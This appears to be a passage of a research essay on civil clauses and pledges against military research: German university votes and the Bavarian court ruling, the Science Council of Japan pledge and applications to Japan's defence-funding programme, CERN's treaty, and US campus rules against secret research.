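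There were no restrictions on military research for the act to remove, contrary to Osna.fm's report. The 26 projects therefore cannot show what happens when a university loses its clause. Germany was rearming in the same period, and the act directed universities to cooperate, so either could explain the increase. A fairer test would compare Bavarian universities with universities in other states that also had no clause. Blume's figures suggest that demand was limited, since 27 of the 33 universities were not taking part even though the law allowed and encouraged them to.

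### What the Bavarian court decided

In February 2025 a group of applicants challenged the act through a Popularklage, a complaint anyone can bring alleging that a Bavarian law breaches a basic right in the state's constitution. The Bavarian Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof, VerfGH) ruled on 3 March 2026. The full text is VerfGH München's *Teilweise erfolgreiche Popularklage gegen Vorschriften zur Kooperation von Schulen und Hochschulen* (2026).

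| Rule for universities | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| They should cooperate with the armed forces | Stands | It is a general rule on cooperation, within the state's power over higher education |
| They must cooperate if the ministry finds that national security requires it | Void | Only the federal parliament may legislate on defence |
| They may not restrict research to civilian uses | Remains in force; complaint inadmissible | The applicants did not show how the ban could breach a basic right |

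The state government had defended the duty to cooperate as a matter of university organisation. The court disagreed because the duty depended on national security and on a request from the armed forces, a procedure it described as foreign to higher education law. Bavaria had therefore legislated in a field that the Basic Law reserves for the federal parliament. The court considered this breach so obvious and serious that it also violated the rule of law under Bavaria's constitution.

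The court then found that the duty also violated academic freedom, but it based this finding on the state's lack of power to legislate. It did not hold that academic freedom always protects universities from compulsory cooperation, so the ruling leaves open whether a federal law could impose the same duty. The immediate effect was small because, by Blume's account, the ministry had never used the duty.

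The court ruled that the part of the complaint against the ban on civil clauses was inadmissible, so it never decided whether the ban is constitutional. The ban stays in force, and someone could challenge it again.

A new challenge based on academic freedom would still be unlikely to succeed, because VerfGH München explained in detail why it saw no possible breach. The ban applies to universities and leaves individual researchers free to refuse military work. In the court's view, it even gives researchers more freedom, since their university can no longer narrow their choice of research goals. Universities can also invoke academic freedom, but only to keep research independent of the state. The court did not think a civil clause served that purpose, because it excludes some research, and a university cannot use its own freedom against its researchers. This reasoning is close to Horn's argument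 that academic freedom belongs first to individuals.

The court considered limits set by universities and by the state. It did not discuss pressure from funders, although FONAS, the association of disarmament researchers, sees that pressure as the reason individuals need a common rule.

Universities have a better legal route in their right to self-government under the Bavarian constitution. The court acknowledged that the ban stops them from using their own statutes to limit research to non-military topics. It left open whether they can sue to enforce the right. If they can, only a university could bring the case, just as only a municipality can complain that a Bavarian law violates its right to self-government. A Bavarian university that wanted a civil clause could therefore still test the ban in court, though the state government would reply that the ban interferes only slightly with self-government.

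Legal doubts also affected debate outside Bavaria. In April 2026 the senate of the Universität Potsdam (2026) amended the minutes of its March meeting to state that courts have found, in some rulings, that civil clauses in university rules violate academic freedom. The minutes do not name the rulings. If the senate meant the Bavarian decision, it overstated what the court found. The Munich judges found that academic freedom does not protect the adoption of a clause, which is weaker than finding that it forbids one.

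### The vote in Kassel

The University of Kassel changed its clause without an order from the state. The clause dated from 2013 and had begun as a student initiative. It stood in the preamble to the university's constitution, which the senate can amend only by approving the change twice. A majority approved a new text in the first vote in June 2026. According to Zivile Universität Kassel, the staff initiative against the change, senators had discussed the plan among themselves for months and shared the wording with the rest of the university only a few weeks before the second vote, due in early July.

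After protests, the second vote moved to 4 November. The University of Kassel's *Discussions on a Possible Amendment to the Constitution* (2026) announced in July that the senate had asked the university's leadership to organise discussions in the meantime. The leadership scheduled these for 13 and 14 October, for university members only, under the title "We Need to Talk". The university's invitation, *Responsibility and Science*, described people's views as very important for the decision.

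The table compares the old clause with the June draft. The day before the final vote, *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (Hog, 2026) still quoted phrases from this draft as the new text.

| Subject | Clause of 2013 | Draft approved in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Exclusively" peaceful goals | Preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy |
| Civilian purposes | Research, development, teaching and study "should" serve them | No such requirement |
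| Technical systems | Researchers develop and optimise them for civilian use | No mention |
| Civilian and military use | No mention of any difficulty in separating them | Researchers and teachers know that the line is a problem |
| Responsibility | No mention of individuals | Researchers and teachers act responsibly and contribute to peaceful coexistence |
| Procedure | None | The university supports them through an "orderly procedure" |

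Defenders of the old clause said the new text abolished it in practice. The host of a Universität Kassel podcast said the senate had only changed it. Both descriptions have some basis, because the university kept its commitment to peace but dropped its commitment to civilian purposes, which had made the rule a limit on military research. An engineer who believes that better tanks deter an attack could now argue that building them helps to avoid war.

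Unlike the old clause, the draft promises a procedure. If this means that someone looks at military projects before they start, the university could know more about them than it did under the stricter wording. But the draft describes the procedure as support for researchers and does not say that anyone could stop a project.

The opposition was large and well organised. In the student ballot, 82 per cent voted to keep the clause, although the campaign's press release did not include the turnout among the university's 21,131 students. The staff petition had 876 signatures by 3 November, according to the education union GEW's page at the University of Kassel, but these included supporters from outside the university. Zivile Uni Kassel reported that nearly 50 professors had signed and that most people at the October discussions had wanted to keep the clause.

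Kassel has 319 regular professors, so roughly one in six signed. Professors hold nine of the senate's 17 seats, academic staff and students have three each, and administrative and technical staff have two. The campaign's visible support was therefore weakest in the group with the most votes. Professors who did not sign may still have liked the old clause or had no strong view.

On 4 November the senate approved the change while about 400 people demonstrated. Students then occupied a lecture hall, and police cleared it early the next morning, according to Universität Kassel's *Kurzzeitige Hörsaalbesetzung beendet* (2026).

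On the Universität Kassel podcast, Stephan Theobald, a professor of hydraulic engineering and the senate's speaker, gave two main reasons for the change, speaking for himself and not for the whole senate. The first was that people inside the university, and especially outside it, had taken the clause for a ban on armaments research. The second was that, in his view, a university's constitution can appeal to researchers but not bind them, because the Basic Law lets them choose their own topics. He added that the same freedom would protect his own work on climate adaptation if a future minister tried to stop it.

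His other reason was dual-use research. A thermal camera on a drone can find people lost in a forest, he said, and it can also find soldiers to attack. But the old clause applied to the purpose of the research, so a camera developed for rescue teams would have complied.

If the clause could not forbid anything, as Theobald says, removing it gave researchers no new legal freedom and only changed how outsiders saw the university. That change would matter most if outsiders such as companies or politicians had been staying away because of the clause or pressing the university to drop it. Zivile Universität Kassel also disputes that the clause was only an appeal, because researchers whose project broke it could not receive additional university money. But there was no committee to find breaches, so this sanction probably rarely deterred anyone.

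### Paderborn and Bremen

Paderborn's senate weakened its civil clause on 8 July 2026, around the time Kassel's second vote had been due. According to the Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn, the university's leadership proposed the change, mainly on the grounds that civil clauses are unconstitutional. The students suspected that this was a pretext, and complained that the legal argument rested on the view of the university's employment lawyer and that nobody had consulted a constitutional expert.

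The students also said that the senate hardly debated the matter. By their account, the final wording arrived shortly before the vote and was presented as agreed by all the non-professorial academic staff, but it came from a list of suggestions by staff representatives in a single faculty. This is only the students' side, but the process was clearly faster than at Kassel, where the delay allowed four months of campaigning. The senates of both universities still weakened their clauses.

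In Bremen, the civil clause in state law is now under pressure. On 3 December 2026 the CDU and the FDP announced that they wanted to abolish the clause and would challenge it in court, Böhm reports. Henrike Müller, who had proposed writing it into the law, is now the state's science senator (minister) and also wants to abolish it.

A new majority might explain a repeal elsewhere, but here someone who supported the civil clause in 2015 has changed her mind while remaining in the same party. It is unclear whether the threat or money persuaded her, since a science senator has to consider university budgets as well as national security.

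The future of the University of Bremen's own clause depends on how the state law ends. If the state parliament only repeals the law, the university senate's 2012 resolution will still stand, though without sanctions. A court ruling that civil clauses violate academic freedom would threaten the resolution as well. The parliament could also copy Bavaria and forbid such clauses.

Michal Kucera, the university's vice-president for research, told Times Higher Education in 2024 that if the separation ended, universities would probably take on work with a military motive but no direct link to warfare, such as secure communications. He also said that universities were already doing dual-use research and that he knew of no research without dual-use potential. If he is right, repeal would change laboratory research less than either side expects, at least at first.

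### Universities that kept their clauses

Most civil clauses still appear to be in place. Times Higher Education reported in 2024 that more than 70 universities had one, and Kassel and Paderborn are only two of them. But nobody keeps an official register, so a decision made as quietly as Paderborn's could easily go unnoticed at another university.

Four universities in Hesse had civil clauses in July 2026. According to the headline of ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026), some were keeping theirs while Kassel considered a change. The other three are probably Darmstadt, Frankfurt and Marburg, which had all adopted clauses by 2015.

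A clause can also remain formally in place while people argue over whether it still applies. At the University of Hamburg, a motion in the student parliament (StuPa) called for the university to end its cooperation with the arms company Thales and broaden its civil clause. The motion also criticised the university's leadership for keeping a related proposal off the academic senate's agenda. The cooperation may not break the clause, because Thales also makes civilian products. But if the senate cannot discuss such a case, people at the university have little chance of finding out whether it does.

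### Threat or money?

In Bavaria, the security threat was the main reason for the act. The state parliament told the court that Europe's security situation had required urgent action, and the government pointed to Russia's attack on Ukraine. The act contained no research funding, and no university had a civil clause to give up in exchange for a grant. The act may still have pleased arms companies in the state, but nothing in the case suggests that they were needed to persuade the legislature.

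Kassel is harder to judge because both pressures were present. In its press release, Zivile Uni Kassel calls northern Hesse a central and still growing location for the arms industry. The university had earlier ended its agreement with Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and Rheinmetall, and opponents of the civil clause could hope for more links with arms companies once the clause was gone.

The budget was also under strain. In July 2025 the senates of Hesse's 14 universities protested against the state's funding plan for 2026 to 2031, and the University of Kassel's *Statement on the Higher Education Pact* (2025) describes broad support for the protest against cuts. The first vote on the civil clause followed 11 months later. GEW saw a connection and warned that growing dependence on third-party funding lets economic and political interests influence research.

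This is circumstantial evidence. Zivile Universität Kassel says that federal, state and local politicians and the arms industry all pressed for the change, but it does not identify a company that made an offer or a project that the clause had blocked. Neither of Theobald's two main reasons was financial. But he would have had good reason not to mention money if it had played a part, so his silence is only weak evidence that it did not.

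Kassel kept its clause for more than four years after the invasion, which suggests that the threat was not the only cause. The timing fits the budget cuts better, but politicians were also pushing harder against the clauses by then. In 2025, the FDP in Hesse proposed abolishing them.

The other Hessian universities faced the same threat and the same state funding plan as Kassel, and at least some of them were keeping their clauses in July 2026, so something local must have made the difference. Possible causes include the arms industry around Kassel and the views of a few senators, but it is impossible to tell from a single university which mattered more. The financial explanation will look much stronger if local arms companies soon begin to pay for military projects at Kassel under the new text.

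The legal argument does not explain the timing either. Herzmann and Horn had made it by 2012, and dozens of universities adopted clauses afterwards. By 2026 senates were more willing to accept it, probably because the war had made it easier to publicly defend working with the armed forces. On the evidence so far, the threat explains why so many politicians and universities reopened the question, while money may help explain which universities acted on it.

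Funding and security pressure may also become harder to separate. Altmann and colleagues expect rising military budgets to leave less money for civilian research, which could push institutions to drop their civil clauses to seek other funds. In that case, the security threat would have caused the funding shortage by raising military spending.

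## Whether money ended the Japanese pledge

### A council without laboratories

The Science Council of Japan (SCJ) began work in 1949 under an act whose preamble committed it to the country's peaceful reconstruction. Odanaka (2025), in *Science for Society, Yes, but How?*, traces this aim to regret over scientists' part in preparing and fighting the war. Odanaka, an economics professor and an officer of the council, takes its side in the later disputes.

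In April 1950 the council declared that scientists would never again take part in research for war. Japan had no armed forces then, so the pledge required little of its scientists. It became more demanding in 1954, when the government created the Self-Defense Forces.

A dispute over American money led to the second statement. In September 1966 physicists held an international conference on semiconductors in Kyoto, and in May 1967 the press reported that the US Army had helped to pay for it. The Physical Society of Japan called a special meeting and resolved to accept no help from any armed forces, Japanese or foreign. In October the SCJ renewed its own pledge. It repeated its 1950 wording about war but now described the forbidden work as research for "military purposes", a wider term because it also covers research for an army that only defends the country.

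The council could not enforce either statement. Odanaka explains that two other bodies, the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science and the Japan Science and Technology Agency, distribute public research money, while the council gives advice and represents Japanese science abroad. It therefore could not cancel a grant, and because it does not employ the researchers it speaks for, it could not discipline a professor. The government was also free to ignore its advice. In 1963 the council called visits by American nuclear submarines undesirable, which put it at odds with the government. From 2001 a new science policy council chaired by the prime minister took over much of its advisory role.

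Some research with military ties continued despite the pledge. Itsunori Onodera, the former defence minister, named Osaka and Kyoto among the universities that took money from the US military. *Security and Research at University* (Nishiyama, 2021) cites a 2020 Kyodo report on seven Chinese universities that help develop equipment for China's army. Forty-five Japanese universities had exchange agreements with them, and nine had done joint research. Nishiyama warns that even exchanges with civilian institutions in China can end up serving its army. He also proposes that Japan consider research institutes like those the US defence department sponsors at American universities. Joint research with such a Chinese university need not be military, but the figures suggest many Japanese universities did not look closely at their foreign partners' military links.

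### What the defence ministry offered

The 2015 ATLA programme was the first large test of the pledge to involve Japanese money. Asonuma, an ATLA official, wrote that year that the line between civilian and defence technology had blurred, and that the ministry had set up the programme to bring in useful dual-use technology. ATLA publishes a list of topics, researchers propose their own projects, and a committee of outside experts chooses among them. The programme pays only for basic research. The largest grants are worth up to ¥2 billion over five years and the smallest up to ¥13 million a year.

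ATLA's March 2026 guide for applicants contains several assurances. The agency will not restrict publication, give researchers secret information or classify their results. A grant does not oblige anyone to join a later defence project. Each project has an ATLA adviser, who may suggest changes but cannot make researchers alter their plans. The selection committee does not consider whether a result could be used in defence equipment.

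If ATLA keeps these promises, it will have addressed much of the SCJ's 2017 complaint about how it chose and supervised projects. But the agency still chooses the topics, and the 23 for 2026 include controlling several drones at once, high-power lasers, hypersonic technology and explosions, alongside AI, materials and medicine. In a 2021 review of the programme, the ministry said ATLA had to run it because the agency is responsible for creating defence equipment.

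The ministry also looks for military uses once a project ends. According to its 2023 review, the officials assigned to each project report on how the armed forces could use the results and share this information with other departments. Since 2020 a separate scheme for "bridging research" has developed promising results further. In one example the ministry gives, a project found a way to make infrared sensors more sensitive with graphene, and a ministry laboratory then studied whether it could build an uncooled sensor on that principle.

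Researchers also share control of their results with the state. Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which campaigns against the programme, objects that researchers must let the state use their results free of charge if it asks, and cannot refuse use by American agencies or arms companies. ATLA's guide partly supports this objection. Researchers who receive a subsidy own their patents but may have to license them to the state and to third parties it names.

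On its present terms, the programme is more mixed than the SCJ's complaints suggested. The ministry and the researchers both shape the topic and can use the results, and the researchers decide on publication. Critics can still reasonably see official direction in the programme because the ministry influences what people study before they apply, even if no official interferes with an experiment.

### How the council adopted its third statement

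In 2016 the Science Council of Japan (SCJ) set up a committee on national security and scientific research, chaired by Atsushi Sugita, a professor in the law faculty at Hosei University. The SCJ lists 15 members, including two university presidents. Takashi Onishi, then also president of the SCJ, led Toyohashi University of Technology, which had won one of the first ATLA grants. He had said publicly that research for self-defence could be acceptable. Juichi Yamagiwa led Kyoto University, which adopted a policy against military research in 2018.

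The SCJ's Executive Council adopted the statement, based on the committee's work, on 24 March 2017 without a vote by the full assembly. The statement asked each university to review its own proposals, so Nishiyama fairly describes it as leaving the decision to universities while hinting that they should refuse. A committee that included both Onishi and Yamagiwa would probably have struggled to agree on more.

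### Twelve years of applications

ATLA publishes figures by the type of institution that leads each project. Its university category includes technical colleges and research institutes shared between universities. The table combines ATLA's series up to 2025 with the 2026 results that Kyodo reported through Sputnik in October. The column for other applications covers companies, foundations and public research institutes, which had made no comparable pledge.

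| Fiscal year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | Other applications | Awards to universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 4 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 3 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 2 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 5 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 1 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 5 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 8 |
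| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 30 |

Despite the two older pledges, universities submitted 58 of the 109 applications to the first call. They submitted only 23 the next year, but applications from others fell by almost exactly the same proportion, so the drop may not reflect a change of heart among universities. ATLA had approved only nine proposals in the first round, which probably discouraged applicants of every kind.

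The figures for 2017 are much better evidence of restraint. The budget grew 18-fold and applications from companies and public institutes almost quadrupled, but university applications fell by one. Over the next three years, with the budget fairly steady, university applications fell from 22 to nine while other applications rose by about a third. From 2018 to 2022, universities led only 14 of the 109 projects that won funding.

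This pattern is hard to explain if the pledge was purely symbolic, because universities stayed away from money that other institutions were increasingly keen to get. The most likely explanation is the 2017 statement, together with the debate around it and the rules that universities adopted in response. The old text alone had not been enough to keep them away in 2015, so the renewed attention probably mattered more than the wording.

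The later rise in university applications does not follow the budget either. Between 2022 and 2026 the budget grew by 28 per cent, while university applications rose to more than 26 times the 2022 figure. By 2026 universities again submitted just over half of all applications, as they had in the programme's first year.

These figures leave out universities that are partners in projects led by another organization. ATLA lets partner institutions stay unnamed, so a university with a strict public position could have joined a company's project in 2018 without appearing in the table. University involvement may therefore have fallen less than the table shows.

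### How the programme changed

Until 2025 ATLA commissioned all the research under its grants, which was one of the SCJ committee's objections. In a March 2025 overview, it announced a new subsidy that pays the full cost of projects researchers undertake on their own initiative. It also replaced one-year contracts with contracts of up to three years for its smaller commissioned projects. The agency said it wanted to make applying easier.

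University applications almost tripled that year, from 44 to 123. Private companies could not apply for the subsidy, and applications in the category that covers companies and foundations rose by only 29 per cent. An ATLA poster shows that 29 of the 49 awards were subsidies. The new terms therefore probably brought in many universities, but they cannot explain why university applications had already quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, when all the research was still commissioned.

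The agency added medicine, including emergency care, infectious diseases and post-traumatic stress disorder, to its list of topics for 2026. Medical projects then received 11 of the 47 awards, more than any other topic. A researcher who would never work on a missile may see nothing wrong with improving treatment for wounds, even if the defence ministry pays for it. Some of the increase from 123 to 291 may therefore come from researchers who never objected to defence funding for this kind of work but previously had no topic to apply under.

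A ministry official told Kyodo that the growth resulted from efforts to promote the programme. Akahata agrees that the ministry's promotion worked, but calls it persistent pressure on universities and says the ministry stresses civilian benefits to hide a military purpose.

In November 2026 Phoenix TV reported that the ministry planned, in principle, to turn the whole programme into subsidies to attract more universities. That would end the commissioned contracts, but the funder and its interest in the results would stay the same.

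### Universities short of money

A shortage of other money might have pushed universities into the programme even if its size did not draw them in. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes universities' growing interest to financial pressure and geopolitical instability. The regional newspaper Shinano Mainichi puts more weight on money, arguing that the state has starved national universities of it since they became separate corporations in 2004 and that this is now drawing them into the military system.

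The state's operating grants to national universities fell 13 per cent, from about ¥1.24 trillion in 2004 to about ¥1.08 trillion in 2024, but roughly nine-tenths of that fall came before the ATLA programme opened in 2015. If the cuts alone had led universities to seek defence ministry funding, applications should have stayed high after the programme opened. Instead, they were lowest in 2019 and 2020.

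Inflation fits the timing better. Prices in Japan began to rise noticeably in 2022 after decades of near stability, so grants that stayed the same in yen bought less each year. In June 2024 the Japan Association of National Universities warned that its members' finances had reached their limit. University applications to ATLA doubled in 2023, nearly doubled again in 2024 and then rose faster still.

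Even if universities won the ATLA programme's entire ¥12.9 billion, the money would replace only about 8 per cent of the fall in their yearly operating grants since 2004. For one laboratory, though, a grant of ¥2 billion over five years can pay for staff and equipment that its university could never afford. This suggests that the financial pressure acts mainly on individual researchers and departments, who then ask the university for permission. The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because Keio University, a private institution that does not receive these operating grants, also won its first ATLA award in 2026.

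The security threat grew at the same time. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that December the Japanese government announced a large increase in defence spending. The science plan that the cabinet approved in March 2026 calls science and technology an indispensable basis for achieving national security goals, according to another Akahata editorial. The war had begun before researchers applied in 2022, but university applications stayed at 11, so the invasion had no immediate effect. It may have had a slower effect by making defence work easier to justify to colleagues.

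These figures alone are therefore not enough to separate the two pressures. But the government offered ¥11 billion in 2017 and universities took little of it for five years, which rules out the simplest financial explanation, that they held to the pledge only until the government offered enough. More plausibly, shrinking real budgets made the money more tempting, the war made it more respectable, and the new terms made it easier to accept.

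### Universities that changed course

Hokkaido University is the best-known case of withdrawal. Its engineers won an ATLA grant in 2016 to study how small bubbles could reduce the drag on ships. In 2018 the university gave up the rest of the grant, citing the SCJ's statement. Most German cases lack this kind of evidence that a university refused money it already had because of a self-restriction. But by 2024 Hokkaido was back in the programme. ATLA's list of that year's awards includes a Hokkaido project on high-power diamond electronics among the largest type of grant.

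Until November 2025, Shinshu University barred its researchers from applying because the armed forces might use their results. In the next round, it won three awards, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. According to Shinano Mainichi, a newspaper in the same prefecture, the university says it reviewed its applications strictly but has not made the procedure clear. The newspaper also accuses the university's leaders of rushing the change and ignoring staff and students who opposed it. Its editorial opposes military research, so the leaders would presumably describe events differently.

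Shinshu University had three successful proposals within a year of changing its rule, which suggests that researchers there already wanted the money and that the old rule had stopped real projects. The promise therefore seems more likely to have been sincere than symbolic.

Nagoya University also won its first award in 2026, along with Osaka. Nagoya's staff and students had adopted a peace charter in 1987 that rejects research for war. Nagoya told researchers who wanted to take part in the 2026 call as leaders or partners to contact its research-security office about three weeks in advance, which gives the university a chance to review each proposal. But ATLA now also requires applicants' institutions to manage research-security risks, so the check doesn't show that anyone considers whether the work is for war.

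Not every university gave way to protests against the programme, even when few were applying to it. In December 2021 researchers asked Utsunomiya University to stop an ATLA-funded project, but Nishiyama records that the university saw no need to. The SCJ had left the decision to universities, so Utsunomiya was free to allow the project.

Akahata counts 40 national universities that have applied at least once, about half of the total. The earlier model of a promise shared by rivals would predict something like this pattern, with a slow start and then a rush as each university sees others accept. Inflation and war, which affected all the universities, would produce a similar curve even if no university copied another. Interviews with the decision-makers at Shinshu and Nagoya could help distinguish these explanations. The model would gain support if they mainly talked about losing ground to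 other universities.

### Pressure on the council

In October 2020, while universities were deciding about the money, Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the 105 new members that the SCJ had nominated. Prime ministers had until then treated these appointments as a formality. All six worked in the humanities and social sciences, and several had criticised the government's security legislation. Suga never gave a specific reason for rejecting them.

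Shinano Mainichi says that the 2017 statement led to the pressure on the council. That is plausible, since politicians such as Onodera openly blamed the council for the lack of defence research. But Suga did not say why he refused to appoint the nominees, so the claim can't be confirmed, and their views on other laws would be enough to explain his refusal.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party set up a team on the role of academics in policy the same month, and by December it had proposed reforming the SCJ. According to Odanaka, the proposals were for more useful policy advice, a legal status separate from the state and a say for outside bodies in recommending members. Reformers argued that a government institution could not be properly independent, and that academies in other rich countries had their own legal personality.

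These disputes did not quickly bring universities back to the ATLA programme, which received 12 university applications in 2021 and 11 in 2022. If the government hoped that weakening the council would free researchers from the council's pledge, nothing in those two years suggests that it succeeded.

In July 2022 Takaaki Kajita, then the council's president, wrote to the science minister that it had become difficult to sort research simply by whether it had dual-use potential and to judge it on that basis. Some newspapers took this as approval of dual-use research. The council replied that it had not changed its 2017 position, and the letter is compatible with its committee's earlier advice to judge research before it begins. Still, a university that wanted to apply could now quote the letter in its favour, and applications doubled the following year.

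Parliament passed the law reorganising the SCJ in June 2025, after the council had asked for fundamental changes to the bill. On 1 October 2026 the council changed from a state institution to a special corporation. The table lists the changes that matter most for its independence, as Odanaka describes them.

| Subject | Before | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The national treasury bears the council's costs | The government "may" subsidise the amount it considers necessary |
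| Oversight | The council is part of the government but runs its own affairs | Auditors chosen by the prime minister check its finances and operations |
| Planning | No comparable evaluation | A committee chosen by the prime minister evaluates its six-year plan |
| New members | Existing members select the nominees | Members still select them, with advice on selection policy from outsiders |

Odanaka finds it paradoxical that a reform meant to make the council independent gives the government more ways to intervene. The expert panel behind the reform argued that a publicly funded body has to accept oversight, but it wanted the auditors to look only at finances, and the law went further. The new rules do not forbid a statement against military research, but the council would have to make one while the government decides on its subsidy and appoints the people who judge its work.

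The council's views have shown few visible changes in the first two months under the law. In its report on the first assembly, Akahata counted 229 members, 104 of whom had carried over from the old council. The new president, Kazuto Kato, promised to protect the council's independence and said security was among the subjects that need ethical judgement informed by history. The six rejected nominees had never taken their seats when their terms ended in September, and Kato said the government still owed an explanation.

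Shinano Mainichi also blames the reorganisation for the spread of applications. The dates only partly support this. Researchers had to apply for the 2025 round by 21 May, before parliament passed the law, and for the 2026 round by 20 May, more than four months before the law took effect. The new auditors and evaluators therefore had no part in either increase, though universities may have concluded from the long dispute that the council was losing influence.

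### Statements that still stand

The SCJ does not appear to have withdrawn any of its three statements. After the 2026 awards, Akahata called on universities to return to the 2017 statement, which makes sense only if it still stands. The Japanese government has not overridden the pledge by banning it, as Bavaria did with civil clauses, though the 2025 law may make the council more cautious about renewing it.

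The national pledge is best described as having fallen partly into disuse. Its text has not changed, but more and more universities act as if it did not apply to them. About half of the national universities have never applied to ATLA, and some of them may still be keeping to the pledge. Shinshu, by contrast, rewrote a rule of its own to reverse it. The SCJ made this easy by leaving decisions to universities, because each one could drop its restriction without asking the council to change the pledge's text.

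Reinterpretation also helped, since a university can now describe an ATLA subsidy as support for its own civilian research. Part of the change was in the programme itself, and some of the 2017 statement's objections no longer fit it as well as they did.

The largest change may be the relocation of military-relevant research to civilian programmes. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat describes a separate system in which the defence ministry and other ministries identify civilian research that matches military needs. For fiscal 2026 they approved 90 such projects in energy, sensing and computing alone, with a combined budget of about ¥130 billion, ten times that of the ATLA programme. National research institutes and contractors do this work under civilian ministries, which share the results with the defence ministry. A university researcher who joined such a project would have a civilian funder and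 perhaps a civilian aim, and so could pass the check on funding and purpose that the SCJ recommended in 2017.

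## Which design features went with survival

A German university senate can usually rewrite its civil clause by majority vote, and a Japanese university could drop its policy on defence funding without asking the Science Council of Japan. Scientists and governments protected some other limits on research more strongly. They wrote one into a treaty, based another on contract terms that an official can check, tied a third to grant money and defined a fourth as a number of days. If such protections matter, these limits should have held up better under similar pressure.

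### CERN's treaty

CERN's limit is the hardest to change. Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available.

Every member state has to accept an amendment in writing, so a single government can block one. Most other decisions need only a simple majority of the Council, where each member has one vote, and two-thirds of the members can approve a major new programme. Unanimity is slow but possible. Amendments that the Council recommended in December 1967 to make room for a second laboratory took effect just over three years later, and they left the sentence on military work unchanged.

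CERN also applies the rule to its partners. In the collection by Altmann and colleagues, John Ellis recalls that CERN turned away an institute after checks revealed that it worked on ballistic missiles. CERN's agreements with non-member countries limit the use of joint results to non-military purposes. But about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries work on projects at CERN, and Ellis admits that it is difficult to monitor whether they all respect the rule.

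The treaty gives CERN and its members much less reason to break it. Member states fund CERN in proportion to their national income, so it does not have to seek grants, and its director-general may accept a gift only if the conditions fit the organisation's purposes. The founding governments also gave up very little by signing. High-energy particle physics has few direct military uses, and the convention lets members withhold information they consider sensitive. France does its nuclear weapons research in a separate division of its atomic energy commission.

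DESY in Hamburg is a useful comparison with CERN because it works in a similar field and also faced the war in Ukraine. DESY's own directors could open a debate on dropping its commitment to peaceful research, while a director-general of CERN who wanted to drop the rule in its treaty would have to persuade every member government. However, armed forces may have more interest in DESY than in CERN, because DESY's X-ray sources are useful for studying materials.

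### Campus rules against secret research

During the Vietnam War, many American students and professors objected to secret military research at their universities. *Scholars and Secrecy* (Carlson, 1967) reported that a growing number of universities were refusing secret government contracts. A Stanford official complained that the Defense Department and other agencies were also trying harder to insert a "right of review" into contracts that would not normally be classified.

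The dispute at Stanford peaked in April 1969. According to A3M's *Historical Archive*, which preserves documents of the protest movement there, students opposed all classified research as well as work on chemical and biological warfare and counterinsurgency. They asked the trustees to end such research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation the university had helped found in 1946. When the trustees' answer did not satisfy them, they occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory to stop classified work there. On 24 April the faculty senate adopted Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), which is still in force.

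Stanford University's policy on openness in research limits secrecy and does not mention military purposes as a reason to refuse a project. With a few exceptions, the university does no research that requires secrecy, and people must have access to a project's data, processes and final results. The university's *Openness in Research Checklist* lists the documents staff should check for secrecy terms, including calls for proposals, award notices and non-disclosure agreements.

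Stanford's rule is easier to apply than a German civil clause because it requires someone to check whether the contract lets the funder block publication, not to decide what a sensor is for. The rule is also narrow, since a professor can take Pentagon money for research that anyone may read. ATLA's grants would probably pass too, because the agency promises that researchers can publish freely.

Columbia's senate adopted a similar rule in 1970. It banned classified contracts and any contract that let the sponsor veto publication, and recommended that the university open up or end its existing classified contracts within a year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Columbia Senate Acts to Prohibit Secret*. Professors could still work part-time advising agencies and companies on secret research if they did not use university facilities. Harvard had taken no classified contracts since the Second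 World War.

Stanford's protesters wanted the university to keep SRI but change it. During the occupation they printed guidelines, now on Altenberg's page *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*, proposing that SRI and the university together become a centre for peaceful research. Stanford instead separated from SRI in 1970. SRI continued to do classified work for the armed forces, and the university's faculty no longer had any say in it. *Planning for research freedom at SRI* (Cook, 1980) described SRI as having a self-perpetuating board and no endowment, and as depending on client contracts for its income. An institute in that position would find it harder than Stanford would to refuse a large defence contract.

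Something similar happened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles. After protests in 1969, MIT decided to give up the laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973 and later developed guidance for the Trident missile. MIT kept its other large defence laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified research away from the main campus.

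In both cases the military research continued with many of the same people, but a different institution became responsible for it. This satisfied professors who wanted an open campus, but not students who wanted less research for the war in Vietnam.

### A pause that led to funding rules

In July 1974 a committee of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours.

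The letter also included a plan for what would come next. The committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories with safeguards that matched the risk, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. There is no well-known case of anyone breaking the pause, but it lasted only seven months.

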